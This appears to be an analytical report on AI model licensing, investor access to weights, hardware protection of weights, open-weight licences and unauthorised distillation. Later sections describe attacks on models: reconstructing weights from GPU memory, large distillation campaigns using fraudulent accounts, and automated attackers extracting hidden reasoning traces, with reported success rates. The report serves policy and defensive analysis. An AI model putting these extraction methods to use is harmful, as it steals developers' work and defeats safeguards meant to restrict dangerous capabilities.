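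Amazon has also obtained early access to fine-tuning for its cloud customers, who can adapt each new Claude model before other companies' customers can. This arrangement does not require Anthropic to release weights to anyone.

Less is public about Google and Microsoft. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) refers to "certain rights" that Google acquired over Anthropic's business. TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying "we don't demand exclusive tech rights", which does not rule out non-exclusive ones. Press coverage of the prospectus describes Microsoft as an investor, reseller and supplier, but does not mention any right to model weights.

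The FTC's findings suggest that at least one of Anthropic's investors had more access than an ordinary customer. FTC staff used their legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They reported that "multiple partnerships" gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technologies. Only one of the three partnerships was with OpenAI, so at least one of those that gave access must have been with Anthropic. The FTC counts models, training methods and source code as core technologies but does not say which of these an investor could see.

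To protect confidential information, the FTC did not name the companies in most of its examples. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A document from the early stages of one partnership listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" as something the companies might share. The FTC also found that one investor saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. These examples could all come from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The documents date from September 2024 or earlier.

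Based on public evidence, Microsoft has explicit rights to OpenAI's weights, while Amazon runs Claude and may build it into its own products. Anthropic may have granted wider rights in contracts that are not public.

### Whether a stake brings deeper access

Internalisation theory predicts that companies will share more technology with firms they own. When the licensee instead owns a stake in the developer, sharing could still be safer, because the licensee would lose money by harming the developer.

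A minority stake is a weak restraint, though. As a hypothetical example, suppose Microsoft could earn an extra $10 billion by using OpenAI's methods in a competing product, but doing so would reduce OpenAI's value by $20 billion. With a 27% stake, Microsoft would lose $5.4 billion on its shares but still gain $4.6 billion overall. The stake alone would deter it only if the damage to OpenAI exceeded about $37 billion. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue gives it another reason for restraint, but only until 2030 or until the payments reach their cap.

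Microsoft's access to weights and methods fits the prediction that ownership brings deeper transfer, but the later history of the partnership fits it less well. In April 2026 Microsoft lost its exclusivity and OpenAI began to wind down the transfer of methods. The size of Microsoft's stake cannot explain the change, because it was still OpenAI's largest shareholder and the Financial Times again valued its stake at $135 billion. A company can also get a valuable licence without owning a stake, as Apple did when it obtained rights to Google's Gemini models.

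Another explanation is that investors bought their rights with money and computing, and received shares as part of the same deal. OpenAI's 2019 account supports this, because it presented licensing as a way to pay for computing. The later agreements also look like trades. In 2025 Microsoft supported OpenAI's reorganisation and obtained rights to its models for longer. In 2026 Microsoft gave up exclusivity and no longer had to worry that OpenAI would declare AGI.

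These investments also cost the cloud companies less than they appear to, because the developer spends much of the money on the investor's own services. The FTC calls this circular spending. One cloud company wrote that it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

However, the amount invested does not explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024. Google has since invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon at least $13 billion. Neither is publicly known to have obtained rights comparable to Microsoft's.

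The developer's alternatives probably matter more. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner describes OpenAI in 2019 as a research lab that needed capital and computing, so Microsoft could ask for a lot in return for $1 billion. Anthropic took money from both Google and Amazon in 2023, and neither could easily insist on exclusive rights while the other was willing to invest without them. By June 2026 Anthropic held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. It still depended on the cloud companies for computing, but it could pay them money instead of trading technology for it.

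OpenAI's alternatives also improved when its deal with Amazon gave it another source of computing and another way to reach customers. Microsoft's exclusivity ended two months later. Bargaining power therefore explains the timing better than ownership does, but two developers are too few for a firm conclusion. It is also hard to separate the investors' stakes from their commercial rights because the investors negotiated both together.

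Deals with suppliers that own no part of the developer would be a better test. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models. If Anthropic runs Claude there, it will put its weights on a competitor's machines without even the weak restraint of a stake in Anthropic, unless SpaceXAI has one that neither company has disclosed.

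## Licensing to unaffiliated companies and to the public

Apple competes with Google in smartphones and has no known stake in it. Yet if press reports are right, Apple's access to Google's Gemini models is deeper than Amazon's or Google's publicly known access to Anthropic's Claude. Other developers go further and publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

### What Google gives Apple

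Google (2026) and Apple announced a multi-year collaboration in a short joint statement on 12 January. Apple would base the next generation of its Apple Foundation Models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. These models power Apple's AI features, including the Siri voice assistant. In the statement, the companies did not give a price or say whether Apple would receive any weights. 9to5Mac reported that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, also declined to release details of the arrangement.

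The Information later reported that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models, some of which fit on a phone. The report relies on one person with direct knowledge of the deal. According to a summary in The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, Gemini produces answers and reasoning, and Apple trains the smaller models on both. Apple would then have permission to distil, which developers usually refuse, as well as the reasoning traces they often hide. "Complete access" could mean either that Apple holds weights its engineers can read and alter, or that it has a locked copy it can query without limit.

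Apple confirmed the distillation in June 2026, when its vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, told journalists that the company had refined four of its five new models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Apple leaves this out of its written account, which describes all five as custom-built in collaboration with Google. The smallest model has 3 billion weights and runs on customers' devices, so Apple now distributes weights that Gemini's outputs helped to shape.

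The fifth and most capable model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Subramanya said it was similar in quality to Google's best models, but in the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, he does not explain how Apple made it. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. His statement does not rule out a version of Gemini that Google built specially for Apple.

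Press reports are the only source for the price. Two months before the announcement, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (2025) cited unnamed people who said Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the agreement told the Financial Times, as quoted by 9to5Mac, that Apple could pay several billion dollars over time under a cloud computing contract. The often-repeated figure of $5 billion is an estimate by Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, an investment firm. In November 2026, Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) reported that the companies had still not disclosed the price.

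A cloud contract charges for computing, whereas a licence charges for permission to use something. The cloud form suits part of this deal, since Apple trained its models on Google's chips and runs the largest one in Google's data centres. It is less clearly suited to a copy of Gemini on Apple's own machines. One possible advantage is that a contract binds Apple even if Google has no copyright in the weights, and it is doubtful that Google has one. No report gives this as the reason for using a cloud contract. Because the deal takes that form, royalty statistics might miss it too.

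| Term | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Apple bases its models on Gemini for several years | Confirmed | Joint statement |
| Apple trains models on Gemini's outputs | Confirmed for four models | Apple's vice president of AI |
| Apple's most capable model runs in Google's data centres | Confirmed | Apple |
| Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres | Reported | One unnamed person, in The Information |
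| Apple trains on Gemini's reasoning | Reported | The Decoder's summary of The Information |
| Apple pays about $1 billion a year | Reported before the deal was final | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg |
| The deal takes the form of a cloud contract | Reported | One unnamed person, in the Financial Times |

### Why Google would share so much with a competitor

The reported fee is small for Google. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, chief executive Sundar Pichai said in the *Q4 earnings call*, and a payment of $1 billion is less than 0.25% of that. Most of the fee could still be profit if Apple pays for its computing separately, because Google had already developed Gemini. But the fee alone seems a weak reason to take a serious risk with the technology.

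If Google had refused to license Gemini to Apple, it would have lost the revenue, and Apple could probably have bought a comparable model elsewhere. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Apple tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google, and cites an unnamed source who said the agreement is not exclusive. Search Engine Journal's *Apple Selects Google’s Gemini For New AI-Powered Siri* cites a Bloomberg report that Apple preferred Google to Anthropic largely because of the financial terms.

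This changes the result of the simple licensing model described earlier. With a loss from copying of 100 and a recovery rate of 0.2, an unaffiliated licensee was the worst choice, with a gain of only 10. If the loss is instead 40, because the licensee could get something similar from a rival, the gain is 50 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 40, or 34. An affiliate yields 28.6 and hosted access 16.8, so the unaffiliated company becomes the best recipient even though the law still allows a recovery rate of only 0.2.

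The two companies also have a long relationship to protect. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* notes that Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on iPhones, 20 times the reported price of Gemini. Apple would be risking that income if it abused Google's technology. The article attributes Gemini's low price to Apple's skill in playing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic off against each other.

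Apple also poses less of a competitive threat to a licensor than a company that sells AI models to businesses. According to Observer, Apple spent $9 billion on property and equipment in its last fiscal year, while Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion this year. These totals cover more than AI, but they suggest that Apple is not trying to match the leading developers' computing power. However, Apple still trains its own models, and a better Siri could help it sell iPhones to people who would otherwise buy phones that run Google's Android.

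OpenAI seems to have judged the risk differently. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it had made "a conscious decision" not to become Apple's custom model provider, so that it could concentrate on its own AI device, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026). That explanation is plausible, since a better iPhone could compete with OpenAI's device, but a company that lost the contract would also have a reason to say it hadn't wanted it.

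Search Engine Journal suggests that Google also benefits because Gemini can reach more than two billion Apple devices. This benefit is probably smaller than it sounds. Google gains little publicity because users see Siri, not Gemini, and it gains no training data because Apple designed the system so that Google cannot read users' requests.

Apple's access contradicts the simple prediction that outsiders receive less than companies with an ownership link. It fits better with a version of the theory that accounts for the buyer's alternatives and how much harm the buyer could do. Apple may still have received less than Microsoft in one respect, because OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to its confidential training methods and nobody has reported that Google did the same for Apple. Google and Apple engineers may have exchanged some know-how while building the models, though. National law again explains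 none of this, because Apple is American too.

### Protecting weights on someone else's machines

A contract alone does not stop a company from copying weights in its own data centre, but hardware can make copying harder.

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why weights are an easy target. When a server starts up, it loads the weights into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. They stay there unchanged while the model answers queries, possibly millions of them. To save time, standard software stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. An attacker who captures the raw contents of the memory can use this regularity to work out where each layer begins and rebuild the model. In an earlier attack called Hermes, researchers reconstructed a neural network perfectly just by recording the traffic between a server's main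 processor and its GPU.

The main defence is confidential computing, in which a chip runs software in an isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chips also encrypt the data they send each other. Before a developer sends its weights, it can use a procedure called remote attestation to check the machine:

1. The chip measures the firmware and software that it has loaded.
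2. It signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version it approved.
4. If they match, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Apple uses this technology in Google's data centres, but does so to protect its users' data. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its devices will send requests only to servers running software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of all the hardware in the system, and requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. An attacker who compromised only one of Intel, Nvidia and Google therefore could not defeat the checks, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Google could use similar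 methods to lock a copy of Gemini held in Apple's data centres, but neither company has said that Google does this.

Confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20%, according to Jain and colleagues, who say that most companies run their models without it. Every component that handles the weights has to support it, because a single unprotected machine can expose them. Confidential computing restricts access to the GPU's memory but doesn't encrypt what is stored there, so someone who physically probes the chip may be able to read the weights. This is a particular problem when the licensee owns the building, because it can work on the hardware for as long as it likes without anyone noticing.

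Jain and colleagues offer a less demanding measure. Their software scatters the weights around the GPU's memory and shuffles their order, so a raw copy is hard to reassemble, while the model runs at almost its normal speed. They aim to make an attack harder and do not promise secrecy. The method assumes that the developer controls the software that runs the model. It could help a developer that rents machines from a cloud company, but not one that hands its weights to a partner to run, because the partner's software must be able to locate all the weights.

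A sealed weight module would be stronger. This tamper-resistant hardware would hold the weights and protect them from theft or misuse. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a sealed module eighth. The paper lists both as work the field still has to do, and engineers have yet to design the module. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell AI security services, though RAND, the research organisation that co-led the study, had independent reviewers check for bias.

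In the simple model, suppose hardware locks cut the chance that an unaffiliated licensee copies the weights from 0.5 to 0.2, but cost the developer 15% of its fee of 50. With the original loss of 100 and a recovery rate of 0.2, the developer gains 42.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 100, or 26.5, compared with 10 without the locks and 19 from an affiliate. Locks could also help the developer show a court that it took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret.

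A lock on the weights could also help the developer end a licence. If the model needed a new key every month, the developer could stop sending keys when the contract expired, much as the owner of a petrochemical process can stop supplying the catalyst. But no lock would prevent a licensee such as Apple from training smaller models on the original model's answers.

### What open-weight licences allow

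A developer that publishes its model's weights can control how others use them only through the licence. Most software licences depend on copyright, which may not cover weights. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, describes a file of weights as "basically data". If he is right, users may not need the permission that a copyright licence grants, and its conditions may bind only people who have agreed to them as a contract.

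Permissive licences avoid much of this problem because they impose few conditions. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is similar but adds an explicit patent licence. Neither forbids training a competing model. DeepSeek's early releases used a custom licence that restricted use, but its more recent models use the MIT licence.

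Custom licences let developers keep more control. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for businesses, lists limits on commercial use, caps on volume, branding requirements and bans on training competing models. Meta imposed such a ban for Llama 2 and Llama 3, but since Llama 3.1 it has allowed people to train other models with Llama if the new model's name begins with "Llama". TechTarget's statement that the Llama licence contains a ban therefore applies only to the earlier versions. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, complains that custom restrictions may be well intended but are often hard to interpret.

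In May 2026, the Linux Foundation released version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a licence designed for AI models. It developed the licence with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, and Nvidia has adopted it. The licence grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, in one document, to whatever the developer publishes. The database rights could matter in Europe, where a developer might otherwise claim separate protection for its training data. The trade secret rights probably matter less for the weights, since publication ends their secrecy, but they could reassure a user who works out something about the training method.

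Under OpenMDW, a user loses its rights if it joins a lawsuit claiming that the published material infringes a patent or copyright. Some open-source licences have a similar rule for patents, but Fontana thinks some people will object to including copyright. For example, a publisher using a model under OpenMDW would lose its licence if it sued the developer for training the model on its books.

| Licence | Training a competing model | Main conditions |
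|---|---|---|
| MIT | Allowed | Keep the copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Keep notices and mark changes; patent rights end if the user sues over patents |
| Llama 3.1 | Allowed if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Separate licence needed above 700 million monthly users; some uses banned |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Allowed | Keep the licence and notices; rights end if the user sues over patents or copyright |

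Few of these releases are open source in the full sense. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that 40 were not closed. None of the 40 met the standard for open-source AI, which requires information about how the developer built the model as well as the weights. Half were "open weights", and the other half were "weights available", a category that can include restrictions on use.

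Cooley notes that a company running its own copy of a freely downloaded model may have no promise from the developer to cover its losses if someone sues over the model's outputs, and has to handle security and monitoring itself. The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to choose an open licence by exempting open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

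### When users ignore the terms

In March 2026, a dispute arose over Composer 2, a model from Cursor, an American maker of coding tools. Cursor had released it without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Users discovered the connection from a model name that Cursor's software exposed. Moonshot's licence, a modified version of the MIT licence, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Cursor's revenue was well above that level.

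Cursor acknowledged that it should have credited Kimi from the start. Moonshot then said publicly that Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial arrangement. This makes the case weaker evidence of a breach than it first appeared, because a separate agreement can replace the terms of a public licence.

The Japanese company Rakuten faced a similar complaint about Rakuten AI 3.0. Users noticed that the model's configuration file identified it as DeepSeek V3, and objected that Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's copyright notice. Keeping that notice is almost the only condition of the MIT licence. Rakuten later added the notice.

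In both cases, public criticism worked faster than a lawsuit could have. It worked because the companies cared about their reputations and had left clues in files that outsiders could see. A company that used an open-weight model privately, or trained it further and removed the identifying names, would be much harder to catch. Licence terms therefore influence well-known companies with visible products more than they influence anyone who intends to misuse a model.

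### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and organisations responded with a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

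The letter's commercial argument is that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own model, paying the highest prices for every task, or depending on one supplier. Many signatories would benefit from open weights. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies rent out the machines. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they keep their most capable models closed.

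The letter concedes that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It still opposes a ban, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses first. It adds that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, because a large community can examine an open model and develop safeguards for it, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts that the law should deal with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

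Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated one and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that a ban would miss the real dangers, because a hostile government could train a powerful model in secret and a terrorist would not be deterred by a rule for American businesses. Amodei instead proposed stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale unauthorised distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

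Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it sells access to closed models and competes with free ones. Compulsory tests could also burden open developers more than closed ones, because a closed developer can fix a problem after release. But the proposal exempts less capable models, and Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't change the merits of the case for testing.

The two sides disagree most about safeguards. Amodei rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The letter supports the first claim with a comparison to open-source software, where many people can find a flaw and the maintainers can publish a correction. The comparison fails for people who want to misuse a model, because they can ignore the correction. Studying an open model may still help researchers make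 later models safer.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack, so a model that is safe to release for one purpose may be dangerous for another. In cybersecurity, a company can use a model to find a flaw in its own software and fix it within days, so the letter's argument is fairly strong. Amodei fears that in biology, a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case.

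One reason to test open-weight models especially carefully is that a developer cannot take back published weights. A developer that starts with hosted access can still publish the weights later if the model proves harmless. Tests designed for hosted models are also not enough, because users can retrain an open model. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and measure what it can do without them. Amodei pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as one possible way to make open-weight models safer.

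## Copying a model through its outputs

With Google's permission, Apple trains its own models on Gemini's answers, a technique called distillation. American developers and the US government say several Chinese companies have done the same with American models without permission. Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights, so a developer can't prevent it just by keeping the model on its own servers.

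### How a student model learns from a teacher

A model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. The student is usually a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text by training on a huge collection of documents. The distiller sends the teacher many prompts in a chosen field, such as programming, and discards the answers that are wrong or badly written. It then trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

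At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability *q* to the token the teacher wrote, the penalty is −ln(*q*). A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of 1.61, and the software adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce it. When the probability reaches 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new prompts much as the teacher would.

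A reasoning trace gives the student far more to imitate than a final answer does. A student trained only on the answer to a mathematics problem, such as 42, learns very little about how to reach it. A trace of 500 tokens trains the student on 500 token predictions, and may show where the teacher made a mistake and how it corrected it. The student can use those steps on other problems.

A teacher can also help train a student without having its answers copied. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a stronger model can remove errors from training data or grade a weaker model's work. When the teacher grades, the student attempts a problem, the teacher judges the attempt, and the training software rewards the student for good attempts. Hiding every reasoning trace does not prevent this.

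Distillation has many authorised uses. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary, while American developers use it for any unauthorised distillation.

### OpenAI's study of reasoning traces

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of how much cyber capability a student gains from exact traces. Each training run started from the same pretrained student and used a teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version gave the student only what a user normally sees, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with tools. The other gave it access to the exact traces.

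After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, the student with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the student with exact traces then did better only when it could use the most computing power tested, and the other student did better with less.

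OpenAI concludes that protecting traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The results modestly support this. An attacker with a difficult target would probably use as much computing power as it could get, which is where the exact traces still helped. But the study measured only what exact traces add to the visible material, and a student may gain a great deal from the visible material alone.

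OpenAI also tested its defences against automated attackers that adapted to the system. Attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

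These figures measure only how often attackers in OpenAI's own test obtained hidden reasoning, so they don't show how much a competitor can learn from ordinary answers. Even a low success rate could matter if an attacker made enough attempts. If 0.9% of a million attempts succeeded, the attacker would have 9,000 traces, although OpenAI would have many chances to notice and close the accounts first.

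OpenAI now trains the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning, and uses separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. Its investigators also look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and ban the whole group when they confirm a violation.

### What developers allege

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February, it accused three Chinese companies of using a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In a June letter to two US senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The American radio station WDEZ reported in September that Anthropic had since given a much higher figure for Alibaba.

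| Accused | Accuser and date | Alleged activity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | More than 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| Moonshot AI | Anthropic, February 2026 | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Alibaba | Anthropic, June 2026 | 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, 22 April to 5 June |
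| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| People linked to Moonshot AI, among others | OpenAI, September 2026 | 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning from more than 4,000 users, in July |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added. The first averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. OpenAI has not published comparable totals, but says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

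On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* includes a translation of the statement. The ministry called distillation a normal practice and accused the United States of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models too. It also complained of "unfair terms" in American user agreements, according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

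Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Alibaba had not responded to Global Times when the newspaper covered the June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic gains if the government penalises its competitors. The totals are also a poor measure of how much material went into training. Anthropic says the services that resold access mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

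### How much distillation contributes

CNAS cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. A third of the extracted material would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims.

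An equal division is also misleading, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it obtained roughly 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than Epoch's estimate for R1. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that DeepSeek nevertheless makes some of China's most powerful models, and suggests that its distillation may have been closer to what every AI company does. Distillation is more likely to have substantially helped MiniMax, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the exchanges.

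A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and that each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that these companies would not put so much effort into distillation if it did not work. Their effort is reasonable evidence of some benefit, but it cannot show whether distillation saved them a month of work or a year.

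### Copyright and trade secrets

A developer that wants to sue a distiller has no obvious legal claim. Copyright is the weakest option, because the model's answers have no human author and the distiller never sees the code. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place the rule that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Patent law offers little more help. Sokhansanj observes that distillation does not by itself use a patented method, and that the leading developers have not claimed it does.

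Trade secret law might protect a developer against this kind of copying, even though it sells its model's answers to anyone with an account. The possible basis is *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about life-insurance quotes. Tiwari, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains that the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million quotes from Compulife's public website and used them to build a competing service. Although any visitor could see an individual quote, the federal appeals court in Atlanta accepted in 2020 that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that using a bot to gather an "otherwise infeasible amount of data" could be an improper way to acquire it. In 2024 the court upheld a finding that the defendants had acted improperly.

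A developer could argue that a million automated prompts are just as improper, but the cases differ. Compulife's competitors obtained information from the secret database, whereas a distiller learns how a model behaves without obtaining its weights. A paying customer also has the developer's express permission to send queries, while Compulife had given the public only implicit permission to look up quotes. The 2024 court also noted that the defendants could not have collected the data without copying the order of Compulife's copyrighted code. Courts elsewhere, including those in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, do not have to follow the ruling.

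Using fraudulent accounts would make the distiller's methods look more improper, but it would not turn ordinary answers into secrets. Developers do, however, try to keep a model's hidden reasoning secret. In July 2026 Sokhansanj wrote that a case involving full hidden reasoning traces would be stronger, but that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining them. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has since accused Moonshot of recovering full traces from Claude. If Anthropic can prove this, it may have a better trade secret claim than any developer could base on visible answers.

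It would still have to show what the traces were worth to Moonshot. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, expects developers to struggle to prove the link between the outputs a company extracted and the abilities of its model.

### Contracts and computer-access law

Contract law is the most direct remedy against a customer who has agreed not to train competing models on a model's answers, though some American courts may refuse to enforce such terms where copyright gives no protection. The bigger problem is that a distiller may not be a customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes companies that buy transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, often from services that resell access and save the conversations without telling their users. These buyers have promised Anthropic nothing, and someone who uses a stolen account may not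 have agreed to the terms either.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a violation depends on which parts of a system a person may enter, not on what the person intends to do with the information. A customer who pays for an account and secretly trains a model on the answers is therefore probably not violating the CFAA.

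The legal position changes if a distiller evades a ban or uses someone else's account. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials to get records from a public state website. The large campaigns that Anthropic describes, with stolen keys and false identities, resemble *Cuomo* more than *Van Buren*. The Center for Data Innovation also thinks such campaigns probably violate the CFAA, but warns that the United States often cannot enforce a criminal case against people in China.

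| Legal theory | Customer using its own account | Distiller using stolen or fake accounts | Buyer of saved transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | No claim | No claim | No claim |
| Trade secret | Weak for ordinary answers | Stronger, especially for hidden traces | Possible only if the transcripts contain secrets and the buyer had reason to know how the seller got them |
| Contract | Best claim, if a court enforces the term | Depends on whether the distiller agreed to the terms | No claim unless the buyer also agreed to them |
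| CFAA | Unlikely | Best claim | Unlikely, if the buyer did not take part in the access |

Congress is considering two bills against distillation, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the BLADE Act. Both cover only foreign adversaries and related entities, so neither would help an American developer against an American competitor. Tiwari proposes a narrow law against systematic extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research and for testing how models compare. Sokhansanj would rather use existing law against fraud and evasion. He fears that a new right over outputs would protect developers' profits more than the public.

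Tiwari's proposal would close a gap, but a court would have to decide when a customer's use became an attempt to replicate the model, which is much harder than recognising a stolen account. A company that builds a coding assistant may send millions of similar prompts for ordinary commercial reasons, so the volume of queries alone would be poor evidence of intent.

### Why technical defences may not deter distillation

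RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. It suggests that broader policy tools may be necessary.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose a company could develop an ability itself for $100 million or distil it for $5 million. If better defences raised the cost of distilling tenfold, to $50 million, the company would still save half. If the defences also made the result only 60% as useful, the full ability would effectively cost about $83 million, still less than developing it. A one in four chance of a $400 million penalty would add $100 million to the expected cost and make distillation the more expensive choice.

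An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, makes a similar case for government penalties. Its suggestions include financial sanctions and adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to them. The Center for Data Innovation doubts that such measures would do much to deter companies that have their government's approval. A company already under American restrictions would also have less to lose from new ones.

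Technical defences also have gaps. CNAS notes that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with the developer. Anthropic may therefore see little of this traffic, although it earns much of its revenue through cloud partners. A distiller can also spread its queries among several providers so that each sees only part of the campaign, which is one reason developers now share warnings with each other. Technical defences also cannot recover transcripts that legitimate users have already saved.

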